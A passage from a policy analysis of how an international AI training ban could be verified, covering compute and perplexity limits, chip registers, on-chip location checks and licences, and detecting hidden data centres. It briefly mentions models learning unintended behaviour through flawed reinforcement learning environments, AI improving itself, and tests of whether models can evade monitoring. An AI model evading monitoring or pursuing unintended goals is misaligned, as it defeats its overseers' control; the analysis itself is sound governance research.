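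Compute also does not reliably indicate how capable a model is compared with others of its time. Transformer reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model had used, but that evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5. A limit on FLOP would have restricted the less efficient company more.

### Post-training and heavy use

A developer can also improve a model a great deal after pre-training. One common method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the training software adjusts its weights to make successful answers more likely. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and from models that reason at length. Pre-training has since begun to improve quickly again.

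MIRI's draft counts reinforcement learning as training, so a developer could not avoid the rules by calling it something else. But the draft sets its limits for each run, and its definitions leave unclear whether several post-training runs on the same model are counted together. A final text would have to settle this, as well as how to count the model's practice attempts, which are inference but also part of training. *A Narrow Path* would require a licence for any modification that increased a model's capabilities, regardless of compute. This removes the counting problem, but somebody would have to test the model before and after each change.

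A training limit does not cover the gains from extra inference that Daley pointed out. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it is much easier to check whether someone is creating a new AI than whether an existing one is doing dangerous work. That is their main reason for wanting a halt before dangerous models exist. Monitoring how such models are used would be far more invasive and might not be possible.

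The work that concerns them most is AI research, since a model that finds better algorithms helps its owner get more out of every permitted training run. In August 2025 they thought existing models were not obviously good enough for this to matter, but AI companies now treat it as a present risk. In late November 2026 Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model by six weeks over concerns about AI improving itself, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that companies not use a frontier-advancing model for AI research for a set number of days after training it.

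A freeze on new chips would not stop this kind of work from growing either. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Most drafts put their numerical limits on training and clusters, so a licensed data centre running an approved model could do more and more AI research without exceeding either limit.

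### Lowering the limits over time

The limits could be lowered as algorithms improve. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that a panel of experts should meet regularly to revise them, with the power to act quickly. They point to the EU's AI Act, under which the European Commission can change the FLOP threshold without putting the whole law through Parliament again. The panel would run a broad set of tests on models. When a model matched its predecessors' performance with less compute, the panel would lower the limit, leaving a large safety margin because the tests are imprecise.

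MIRI's approval rule would supply some of the evidence. Inspectors would see the code of every declared run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and could test the resulting models, so they would notice if medium-sized runs started to produce more capable systems. They would not learn about a better algorithm if its inventor kept it secret.

Political approval for a new limit could take longer than the technical decision to change it. In MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body can change a limit immediately if waiting would create a security risk, but the change expires after thirty days unless the treaty's Executive Council approves it. The council's initial members are the United States and China, and each has a veto, so either country could bring back the old limit by refusing to approve the change.

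Even if both cooperated, they could not keep lowering the ban's threshold for long. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, the parties would have to lower it from 10^24 FLOP to about 1.7 × 10^23 after one year and 2.8 × 10^22 after two to keep preventing the same capabilities. After three years it would be below 10^22, in the range that MIRI's draft now leaves unrestricted. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to complete a run of 10^24 FLOP, but only 51 days to complete one of 2.8 × 10^22. For the smaller run to take five years on unregistered hardware, the parties would have to register anything faster than about half an H100, which would include every high-end AI chip in the world.

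According to Scher and colleagues, if the trend continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually be powerful enough to train dangerous models. They doubt that anyone could monitor those machines, and they think it would be wrong to try. Koopmanschap and Barten add that improvements in hardware, and in training over slow connections, also make monitoring harder, because they let developers fit the same work into smaller sites or spread it across more of them. Counting in H100-equivalents allows for faster chips, but if chips became twice as fast, half as many would reach the limit, and inspectors would have to find them in a smaller room.

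### Restricting research

MIRI's draft aims to slow the trend itself by restricting research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also restrict research on methods for training across scattered sites, advances in AI chip manufacturing, and more efficient chip designs. The technical body would decide which projects to prohibit and which to allow under supervision. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted.

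Such rules on what researchers may discover could make a compute limit last much longer. If they cut the yearly efficiency gain from sixfold to 1.5-fold, a rate invented here for illustration, a hundredfold reduction in the compute needed would take about 11 years instead of 2.6.

Scher and colleagues argue that checking is feasible because few people do this work. They estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff between them, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Governments could interview these people, keep track of where they work, and place auditors in organisations whose projects come close to the prohibited areas. The list of approved training techniques would also help, because an inspector who found an unfamiliar method in a developer's code would have evidence that somebody had done restricted research.

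States have controlled knowledge before. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even in private. The United States also treated cryptography as a military export until 1996. Neither example is entirely encouraging. American courts have never settled whether the nuclear rule is constitutional, because the government dropped a 1979 case that might have tested it. Research on algorithms is also harder to control than nuclear research, because a person can do it with a notebook and a modest computer, without materials that a state can lock up.

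Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea, and that they propose it only because they see no alternative. They expect intelligence agencies to notice large secret efforts, but admit that a few researchers with common hardware could pursue a different approach to AI. This is a serious problem for their plan, because MIRI's compute limits would last for decades only if governments also policed ideas, and compute became the basis for monitoring because ideas are so hard to police.

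### Limiting perplexity instead of compute

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a measure that would register better algorithms automatically. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November, he argued that companies should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text after pre-training. For each fragment of a test text, the model assigns a probability p to the fragment that actually comes next. The average of −ln p over the whole text is the model's loss, and

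perplexity = e^loss.

A model that always predicted the next fragment with certainty would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments.

OpenAI measures its models' loss on its own computer code, which it keeps out of the training data. The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 when its models began to solve open mathematical problems, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). If the loss uses natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to about 2.1. Under Pachocki's plan, companies would adopt common limits on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

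This would deal with the main weakness of a FLOP limit. If a new algorithm let a developer reach the same loss with a tenth of the compute, the model would still hit the limit at the same point. For this reason, a staff member at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, called the idea "directionally much better than just compute" in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes.

Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss figures and offering to work on shared measures, but he objected to basing a limit on loss. His best evidence concerns reinforcement learning, which happens after loss is measured. Faisal reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines results from many tests into one score, statistically adjusting for differences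 in their difficulty, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, about 0.876, but scored only 137, so a limit on loss would have stopped it before the more capable o3.

Kaplan also thinks a developer could easily get around the limit by changing its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as strong. He expects a limit on pre-training to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, where he sees a greater risk that a model will learn unintended behaviour. His evidence, reported in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), is that flaws in some of Anthropic's thousands of reinforcement learning environments contributed to recent incidents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, highlights another of Anthropic's concerns, that companies could use the waiting time to look for better ways to train.

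The comparison of GPT-4.5 and o3 is a strong objection to using loss as the only limit, but Pachocki's proposed common limits would include other measurements. The risk of manipulation seems more damaging for an international agreement, because a government that wanted to cheat would have a strong incentive to try it and a rival would have trouble proving it.

Inspectors would also need a common test. Each company now measures loss on its own private code, so inspectors could compare the shapes of the two companies' loss curves but not their heights. Companies also divide text into fragments differently, which changes the measured loss. An international body could write a secret test text and measure loss per character, but it would have to run the test on each developer's model and keep the text out of the training data. The Rupture Brief points out that OpenAI's essays don't name an outside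 body to do this.

Kaplan would add a score for the finished model's abilities, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants outside auditors inside the companies to check the results. These measures would catch the gains from reinforcement learning that perplexity misses, but like perplexity they work only on models a developer lets someone test. Most of them also come after training. An inspector could use the results to ask a company to delay a release or keep the model out of its research, but the model MIRI's treaty was meant to prevent would already exist.

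## Tracking chips and building controls into them

The best time for inspectors to start tracking a chip is before it leaves the factory, because only a few companies can make one.

### From the factory to the data centre

A fabrication plant, or fab, prints circuits onto a disc of silicon and cuts the disc into separate processors. Printing the finest circuits requires machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. A packaging plant then mounts each processor next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep it busy. Server makers build the finished chips into machines, often with eight chips in each, and sell the machines to cloud companies, laboratories and governments.

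Koopmanschap and Barten think a regime could track every new chip because so few firms handle the early stages of chip production. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors and dominates CoWoS, the packaging method for leading AI chips.

| Stage | Main firms | What an inspector would record |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML | each machine's serial number and location |
| Fabrication | TSMC | discs started, working processors, rejects |
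| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | stacks made and where they went |
| Packaging | TSMC | each finished chip's identity number |
| Sale | Nvidia and other designers; server makers such as Dell and Super Micro | chip numbers in each server, buyer, delivery address |
| Installation | the data centre's operator | chip numbers found on site, compared with the sales record |

These records are most useful in combination. An H100 has five working stacks of memory. Suppose the memory makers report sending 5.5 million stacks to a packaging plant, and the plant reports one million finished H100s. The plant would have to account for the remaining 500,000 stacks, enough for 100,000 more chips. The fab's output gives a less exact check because some processors on every disc are defective, and the share varies.

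Tracking gets harder after the sale. Chips pass through distributors and resellers, break down, go back for repair and change owners, and the register has to record each of these events. If an owner reports a chip as scrapped, an inspector needs to see the remains.

Koopmanschap and Barten would also have states refuse by default to let chips or chip-making equipment leave the regime, and require any chip factory that inspectors could not track to stop production. They consider this technically sufficient today, partly because a secret factory able to make frontier AI chips would be too large and complex to build. If tracking failed, governments could halt all chip production. Seven of the eight proposals they reviewed include a register of chip locations, but only two include measures to detect illegal trade in chips.

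The analysis does not cover politics, including how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. China has its own manufacturer, SMIC, which makes AI processors for Huawei, so a register based on TSMC's records would miss some Chinese chips, and foreign inspectors would need access to Chinese fabs too.

### The chips that already exist

Tracking new production does not cover chips that customers already have. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from the research organisation Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch attributed 1.12 million to China without naming a company. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners.

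Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that figure as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, not as an estimate of how many chips have been hidden, since some may belong to small companies that never announced their purchases. A hidden cluster could reach that limit only if one operator gathered all the missing chips together.

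But a violation would take far fewer than a million chips. If the chips are about as fast as H100s, 1% of them (10,000) could do the 100-day run described earlier, which would use 35 times the limit in MIRI's proposed ban.

Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't establish where it is. Epoch identified the buildings that house about 15% of the chips, or roughly 3 million, so most of the chips with a known owner are in places that its public catalogue does not identify. A smuggled chip might even count as traced if the records still showed its first buyer.

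An inspectorate should be able to do better than Epoch, which worked from public sources. It could require Nvidia and the server makers to open their sales records, then ask each buyer to present the chips or show who bought them next. Chips that nobody could account for would give inspectors leads in their search for undeclared data centres.

### What smugglers have managed to move

The American ban on exporting advanced chips to China, which began in 2022, is the closest thing to a test of chip tracking. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee that, to his regret, he believed people were smuggling computers that contained Nvidia chips. He blamed leaks along a vast and complicated supply chain.

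In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a smuggling network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. In March 2026 it charged three people with illegally transferring servers and AI technology worth $2.5 billion to China, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (2026), citing NBC. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, $2.5 billion would buy up to 80,000 chips, although servers contain other expensive parts.

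A letter that month from Senator Cotton's office cited the arrest of Super Micro employees, apparently in the same case. It also cited a report in which a US official said the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a model on Nvidia's best chip despite the ban. Separately, a federal indictment alleges that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer, helped divert Nvidia's technology to China. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

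Prosecutors seldom explain what first alerted them to a case, but Singapore did after charging three men with fraud in February 2025. The men had allegedly deceived suppliers about who would use servers worth about $390 million, which may have contained Nvidia chips. The home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said the police had acted on an anonymous tip.

These cases show that people have sold controlled chips in quantities large enough for a serious training run. We can't tell from them how often smugglers succeed, because nobody knows how many shipments went unnoticed. Export controls are also weaker than the proposed regime in one respect, because they require permission for a shipment but provide no routine way to check where the chips are a year later.

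### Checking location by signal delay

A chip could help prove its own location. A trusted server sends it a random number, and the chip signs the number with a secret key and returns it. The server checks the signature and measures how long the exchange took. Because a signal in optical fibre travels at about 200,000 km per second, a round trip of 10 milliseconds gives a maximum distance of

200,000 km/s × 0.010 s ÷ 2 = 1,000 km.

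The chip may be much closer, since cables seldom run straight and equipment along the way takes time to pass the signal on. Extra delay can only make a chip look further away than it is. A careful inspector would still allow for the signal travelling partly by radio, which moves at about 300,000 km per second, and would set the maximum distance at 1,500 km.

Suppose a server in Singapore checks a chip that an exporter has licensed for Malaysia. Hainan, in the far south of China, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is not there or on the Chinese mainland, which is farther away. For a data centre in northern Vietnam, close to the Chinese border, the inspector would need a nearby server and a much faster reply. Measurements from several servers narrow the area further, because the chip must be within range of all of them.

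The method suits export controls, which mostly concern the country a chip is in. Inspectors checking compliance with an agreement between the United States and China would also need to know whether a chip was still in its declared building. An unexplained delay of one millisecond adds about 100 km of uncertainty, so a chip could be moved to another site in the same region without failing the test. Inspectors would need a trusted server in or very near the data centre to detect such a move.

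A successful check also shows only where the device holding the key is, and MIRI warned that a well-resourced attacker might extract the key from the chip. A missing reply is ambiguous, because the chip may be switched off, broken or on a network with no outside connection. If inspectors checked all 20.2 million chips every day and a hypothetical one in a thousand failed to answer for innocent reasons, they would have about 20,000 false alarms a day.

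Location checks are closer to use than any other on-chip control, and they can work on chips already sold. Developers have demonstrated delay-based checks on H100s (Dorsey 2026, *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*). Alphabet reportedly uses something similar to protect its own AI chips from theft (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*).

Nvidia has a tool of this kind, called Fleet Intelligence. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it would require the tool at neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The tool uses signal delay and server data to judge whether chips are in authorised places, and it covers more than 100,000 chips (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track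 GPU Locations*). That is about half of one percent of the chips in Epoch's count. Nvidia will also check sites in person (Udinmwen, 2026, *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*).

Even perfect location data would not reveal who is using a chip, because a company in China can rent one in Malaysia over the internet. Martin reports that Nvidia is also implementing new US rules on such remote access, particularly in Malaysia and Singapore. Under such rules, cloud companies must identify their customers. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers this straightforward for a single provider but points out that a customer can spread its work across several providers or countries. The providers would have to share information to notice this.

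### Signed usage reports

The other proposals use the chip to record or restrict what its owner does. The simplest is a signed usage report. H100s already have counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses, power use and traffic to other chips. If the chip signed the readings with its secret key, an inspector could confirm which chip they came from and that nobody had altered them on the way.

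If the operator of a site with 10,000 H100s supplied reports for only 9,000, the other 1,000 could have performed 3.1 × 10^24 operations in 90 days at 40% of full speed, three times the limit in MIRI's proposed ban. The inspector would therefore need a report from every chip in the register, including those the operator says were idle.

A usage report shows how much work a chip did, but not what the work was for or which chips worked on the same model. An inspector would have to compare the reported totals with the operator's description of each job.

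Ansari regards existing counters as the cheapest way to meter chips and the weakest against an adversary. They were designed for finding faults, and the chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls it, can access them. He recommends them for domestic regulation of cooperative cloud companies. A firmware update could in principle add signed reports of their readings to chips already in use, but the owner would have to install it.

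### Licences that expire

A second proposal would make a chip stop working unless a regulator kept renewing its licence. In a design by the researcher James Petrie, described by Ansari, a small security circuit on the chip holds an allowance of computing work. When the allowance runs low, the circuit generates a random number, which the owner sends to the regulator. The regulator signs a new licence for that number, and the circuit checks the signature before adding to the allowance. The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. When the allowance reaches zero, the circuit blocks essential parts of the chip.

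Petrie would put thousands of these circuits on each chip, so that an attacker could not unlock the chip by disabling just one. Each circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would use fewer than 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

The size of the allowance determines how much computation a thief or smuggler could do before the chip stopped. An allowance of 10^21 FLOP would last an H100 about 29 days at 40% of full speed. But 1,000 stolen chips with full allowances could perform 10^24 operations, enough to reach MIRI's limit. The regulator could issue smaller allowances, but it would have to renew them more often, and a late renewal would be more likely to stop legitimate work.

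Under this system, any chip still running must have had a valid licence recently. The regulator could demand a location check or a usage report before each renewal, since the licence alone does not show where the chip is or what it is doing. Unlike a register, licensing would also limit the use of chips that inspectors had lost track of.

The version with dedicated circuits can only be built into new chips. Petrie proposed a simpler firmware version in 2024, and estimated that chips with certain common security features could support it within a year. The H100 appeared to have those features. He warned that the firmware version would remain vulnerable to physical attacks. Owners would also have little reason to install an update that let a regulator switch off their chips, unless a law or treaty required it.

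### Limits on links between chips

Large training runs need fast connections between chips, because all the chips must keep adjusting the same model. If a model has 100 billion weights and each adjustment takes up two bytes, one full set of adjustments is 200 gigabytes. A connection of 400 gigabits per second can carry that in 4 seconds, while one of 1 gigabit per second needs almost 27 minutes, and training may repeat this transfer many thousands of times. A chatbot's written reply, by contrast, is usually only a few kilobytes.

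A regime could allow fast links within a small group of chips and slow links between groups. Each group could still run models for customers, but the groups would have trouble training a large model together. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed restrict the speed or delay of connections. An inspector would need proof that the restriction was active, such as a signed report of the chip's settings.

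Manufacturers already know how to make chips with slower links. After the United States restricted exports in 2022, Nvidia made the H800 for China, with less than half the H100's link speed between neighbouring chips. DeepSeek adapted its software to the slower links and trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s. A limit meant to prevent training would have to be much stricter. Researchers are also developing ways to train with less communication between chips, which would make a fixed limit less effective over time.

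Firmware might be able to impose lower speeds for chips already in use, but the limit would be only as secure as the firmware. A permanent hardware limit would apply only to new chips, and it would also affect lawful users whose models are too large for one group.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

The most ambitious proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), would place a second processor between the AI chip and everything connected to it. This "guarantee processor" would sit with the chip in a protective enclosure and examine every instruction and data transfer. It could count the operations in a training run without counting any twice, and stop the run at an agreed limit. The rules would be in software, so governments could change a limit without replacing the chips.

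FlexHEG could in principle prove more than the other controls, because it would monitor the work itself as well as the totals. Ansari also considers it easier to protect than thousands of circuits spread across a chip. But an attacker would have only one processor to defeat, and nobody has published how much the checking would slow down the AI chip.

Ansari found no working prototype of this kind of on-chip metering in the research he reviewed, and he rates it as still needing research and development. He cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use, or five and a half to eight years in total. If algorithms kept improving sixfold a year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall about 19,000-fold in five and a half years.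 If a government waited for FlexHEG before agreeing to limits, the limits it had in mind might no longer matter.

Ansari warns that governments can build such controls into most of the world's chips only while a few manufacturers dominate production. He thinks that period may last about as long as it takes to develop the controls.

### What if the owner opens the chip?

These controls work only if the owner cannot secretly alter the chip or copy its key, but the owner has the chip in its own building and can take as long as it likes. Defeating the protection would take money as well as skill. If it cost $5,000 per chip, an invented figure, a developer would pay $50 million to do it to 10,000 chips that had cost about $310 million. That expense might deter a company but would hardly deter a government that had already decided to break a treaty.

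Ansari argues that a treaty only needs chips that reveal tampering rather than prevent it, much as a seal on a nuclear container shows an IAEA inspector that someone has opened it. This is a more realistic standard for declared facilities, where an inspector can return and examine the enclosure. It offers little protection in a hidden facility, because no inspector would be there to see the damage. Chips there have to resist the attack for long enough to prevent the violation.

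### Congress and the chipmakers

In early December 2026, the United States was close to requiring location checks for advanced AI chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make exporters adopt ways to check where the chips are. An August 2025 text of the bill gave the government a year from enactment to require location verification before export (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. The Business Times reported that by 9 December the bill was in the House's final version of the annual defence act, which Congress was on track to pass within days.

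The revised Chip Security Act may require much less than the tracking its supporters describe. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possible ways to comply. A signed legal statement is far weaker evidence than a signal from the chip. The office expected the work to require ten more full-time employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. The bill also leaves out most controls built into the chip. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an earlier draft did not require kill switches and left slowing chips down and gathering usage data to a later study.

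Chipmakers opposed the bill. In the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), John Neuffer, president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, called the mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" and warned that they could undermine trust in American chips abroad. CCIA and other industry groups asked Congress to have the industry and the US standards institute, NIST, evaluate the technology before requiring it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replied that the industry was demanding proof at global scale while opposing the deployment that would provide it.

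Nvidia's position undercuts the claim that tracking is infeasible. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former chip designer who co-sponsored the bill, said the company's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm his account, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Two weeks later the company announced its requirement for overseas neoclouds. The worry about trust is stronger, since foreign customers may buy elsewhere if they think Washington can watch or disable their machines. Some of the bill's supporters also have a commercial interest in it, since three companies that wrote to Congress in its favour develop location technology, according to Sputnik.

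Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced AI chip and a check before the chip could connect. The bill would put expiring chip licences into American law for the first time.

### China's objection

China has treated tracking and control features in chips as a security threat. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip the company designed for the Chinese market, and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia answered that its chips contained no backdoors or kill switches, and argued that adding them would help hackers.

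Beijing has reason to worry that a licence that lets a regulator stop a forbidden training run would also let whoever controlled the licensing key stop a hospital's computers or a military system during a crisis. American officials would have the same worry about a Chinese key.

A treaty could require signatures from both governments to change the rules on a chip, so that neither could use the controls alone. Either side could still block renewals by withholding its signature. Letting the chips keep working by default during a dispute would prevent this, but a violator could then start a dispute to gain time. Both governments would also need to inspect the design. Petrie and his colleagues recommend open-source security components for the guarantee processor, which would make inspection easier, but the two sides would still have to check that the factory had built the chip to the published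 design.

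## Finding undeclared data centres

Even a complete register of new chips would omit older ones, including the million or so that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to stay unaccounted for. An operator training a model with these chips has to house them, supply them with electricity and remove their heat. Inspectors can look for signs of these activities from outside. Their chances of finding a site depend mostly on its size, because a small data centre looks like many ordinary buildings and uses no more power than they do.

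### What satellites and aircraft can show

Epoch AI recognises large AI data centres in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations. If its researchers can't find a site in published images, they search documents such as building permits for the site's address. They then compare images from different dates to see when builders cleared the land, put on the roofs and finished work. Even low-resolution pictures from the Sentinel-2 satellites show cleared land and new buildings.

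Cooling equipment also gives a rough idea of how much computing a site can do, since almost all the electricity that chips use becomes heat. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a Google data centre in Nebraska has the computing power of 199,000 H100s and a capacity of 237 megawatts. The estimate combines images, a model of the cooling equipment, regulatory filings, and information about chip supply and efficiency. *Google Omaha* names Google DeepMind as a user only speculatively. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch's researchers say that even a perfect analysis of a site may not reveal who uses it, or how much. They also expect to miss data centres that no news report or database mentions, and note that many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of compute.

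Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellite images can distinguish AI data centres from other data centres, and think the images may not always distinguish data centres from other industrial buildings. Infrared images help somewhat, because a data centre runs day and night and may stay within a narrow range of temperatures while other buildings warm up and cool down. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* considers infrared particularly promising for concealed sites, since the heat is hard to mask. But heat shows only that a building uses a lot of power, as a bakery or a foundry also does.

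Aircraft and drones can photograph details a few centimetres across, from an angle as well as from above. The photographs show only the outside of a building, and the aircraft need permission to fly over it. Vibration and noise sensors work only near a suspected site, so Koopmanschap and Barten regard them as a way to confirm a suspicion rather than to search. Intercepting communications would help little, because the most distinctive traffic of a training run passes between chips inside the building.

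The IAEA already uses satellite images to check what states tell it and to plan inspections. Baker and colleagues propose using images similarly, along with visits to suspect sites and records from suppliers of specialised data-centre equipment. A treaty could also forbid interference with satellite monitoring, as the START nuclear arms treaties did.

### How detection fades with size

Koopmanschap and Barten worked out what a data centre of each size looks like from outside. The last column of the table is calculated from the limit in MIRI's proposed ban and the 40% utilisation used in earlier examples.

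| Site | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Where else it is found | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | tall cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | mostly very large buildings | 3 days |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | air-cooled chillers | hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | 29 days |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 MW | ordinary air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings | 10 months |

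The largest of these sites stands out because it has more cooling equipment than is usual for a building its size. Ten thousand H100s fit into about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do. A row of towers beside a small building is therefore worth a closer look. A site with 100 H100s fits into a 12-metre shipping container and has no distinctive equipment outside.

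The best test of this reasoning is a classifier by the researcher Joshua Clymer that identifies data centres from satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. They conclude that detection is mostly reliable above about 10,000 H100-equivalents and much less reliable below that.

Four sites are a very small sample. A classifier that found half of all small data centres would still miss four in a row one time in sixteen. The four sites drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts, and the test included nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so detection could start to fail anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure rests on this single study and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. A national search would also need a very low rate of false alarms.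 If a classifier hypothetically flagged 1% of 100,000 industrial buildings by mistake, inspectors would have to check 1,000 buildings needlessly.

All of this assumes that the operator is not trying to hide. If it is, Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could not rule out undeclared sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although a site at the upper end would be hard to conceal. They describe this range as very uncertain because there is little public research on concealment and nobody outside the intelligence agencies knows what those agencies can detect by combining their methods.

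Under an agreement with a limit as low as MIRI's, satellites could miss a site that breaks the ban even if its operator does nothing to hide it. A site with 1,000 H100s could break the ban within a month but is too small for satellites to pick out reliably.

### Electricity records

Electricity use is harder to avoid than a cooling tower, and it gives inspectors evidence that doesn't depend on how a building looks. A utility can easily notice a 10-megawatt data centre, but can't easily distinguish it from other large electricity users. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres of at least that size worldwide, which they consider an undercount. The United States alone also has 137 known cryptocurrency mines, with a combined capacity of about 10,000 megawatts, and smelters, paper mills and chemical plants that run around the clock. A 0.1-megawatt data centre uses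 about as much electricity as many mid-sized businesses, of which the country has millions.

Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, is more optimistic about finding small sites. He considers an operator who divides a training run among many of them. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a while and then exchanges its changes with the others, so the sites need to communicate much less than the chips in a normal training run. The smallest site he examines has 16 H100s, the largest cluster that MIRI's draft would leave unregistered.

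His estimate of its power use starts from a server with eight H100s, which has a rating of 10.2 kilowatts and in practice runs at about 80% of that. Cooling adds roughly 60%:

2 servers × 10.2 kW × 0.8 × 1.6 ≈ 26 kW.

An average American household uses 1.2 kilowatts, so the site needs as much electricity as about 20 homes. Parshall concludes that the site could not run unnoticed on a household meter, which leaves about 20 million commercial and 1 million industrial meters to consider. About 85% of the commercial meters are smart meters, which can record consumption every hour or every 15 minutes.

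He would screen these meters by average load and by load factor, which is average load divided by peak load. A business that closes at night typically has a load factor of around 0.5, while a training site that runs nonstop has one close to 1. Of 796 sampled buildings that averaged at least 50 kilowatts, only six had a typical monthly load factor above 0.9. In a national model of 492,000 such buildings, between seven and eight did.

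These two results differ more than they may seem to. If the share in the sample held for all 492,000 buildings, about 3,700 would look like training sites. Inspectors could visit that many in a year, but the figure excludes the roughly 450,000 buildings that average between 25 and 50 kilowatts. A 16-chip site on its own meter would fall into that group.

Utilities could also measure further up the grid. Feeder lines carry power from substations to customers. The United States has about 200,000 of them, and most have a monitor where they leave the substation. Parshall writes that a site with its own meter is almost always easy to identify from feeder data, but the tests in his appendix give less reason for confidence. He added the load of a 16-chip site to recordings from the Caltech campus and tested whether software could detect the moment the site switched on. At the main meter of one building,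 which drew about 250 kilowatts, the software detected 98% to 100% of cases. On a part of the network carrying 1.2 megawatts, it detected about a fifth in spring and summer and none in winter. Where the campus drew 5.5 megawatts, close to the peak load of a typical feeder, total load gave no useful signal. Some of his other measurements worked better, but customer meters seem more dependable to search.

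Feeder monitors would also raise too many false alarms for now. Parshall's detectors, which look for the repeating rhythm of a training run, were meant to raise at most one false alarm a day per meter, but some raised far more. Even one a day on each of 200,000 feeders would add up to six million false alarms a month.

### Hidden loads that utilities have found

Utilities have searched for hidden loads of this size before, mostly from cannabis growers and cryptocurrency miners. Parshall collected cases from nine countries. Sacramento's utility gave the police lists of customers whose power use averaged more than about 3.8 kilowatts, a seventh of what a 16-chip site needs. Malaysia's utility used smart meters to detect 5,133 electricity thefts between 2021 and 2025.

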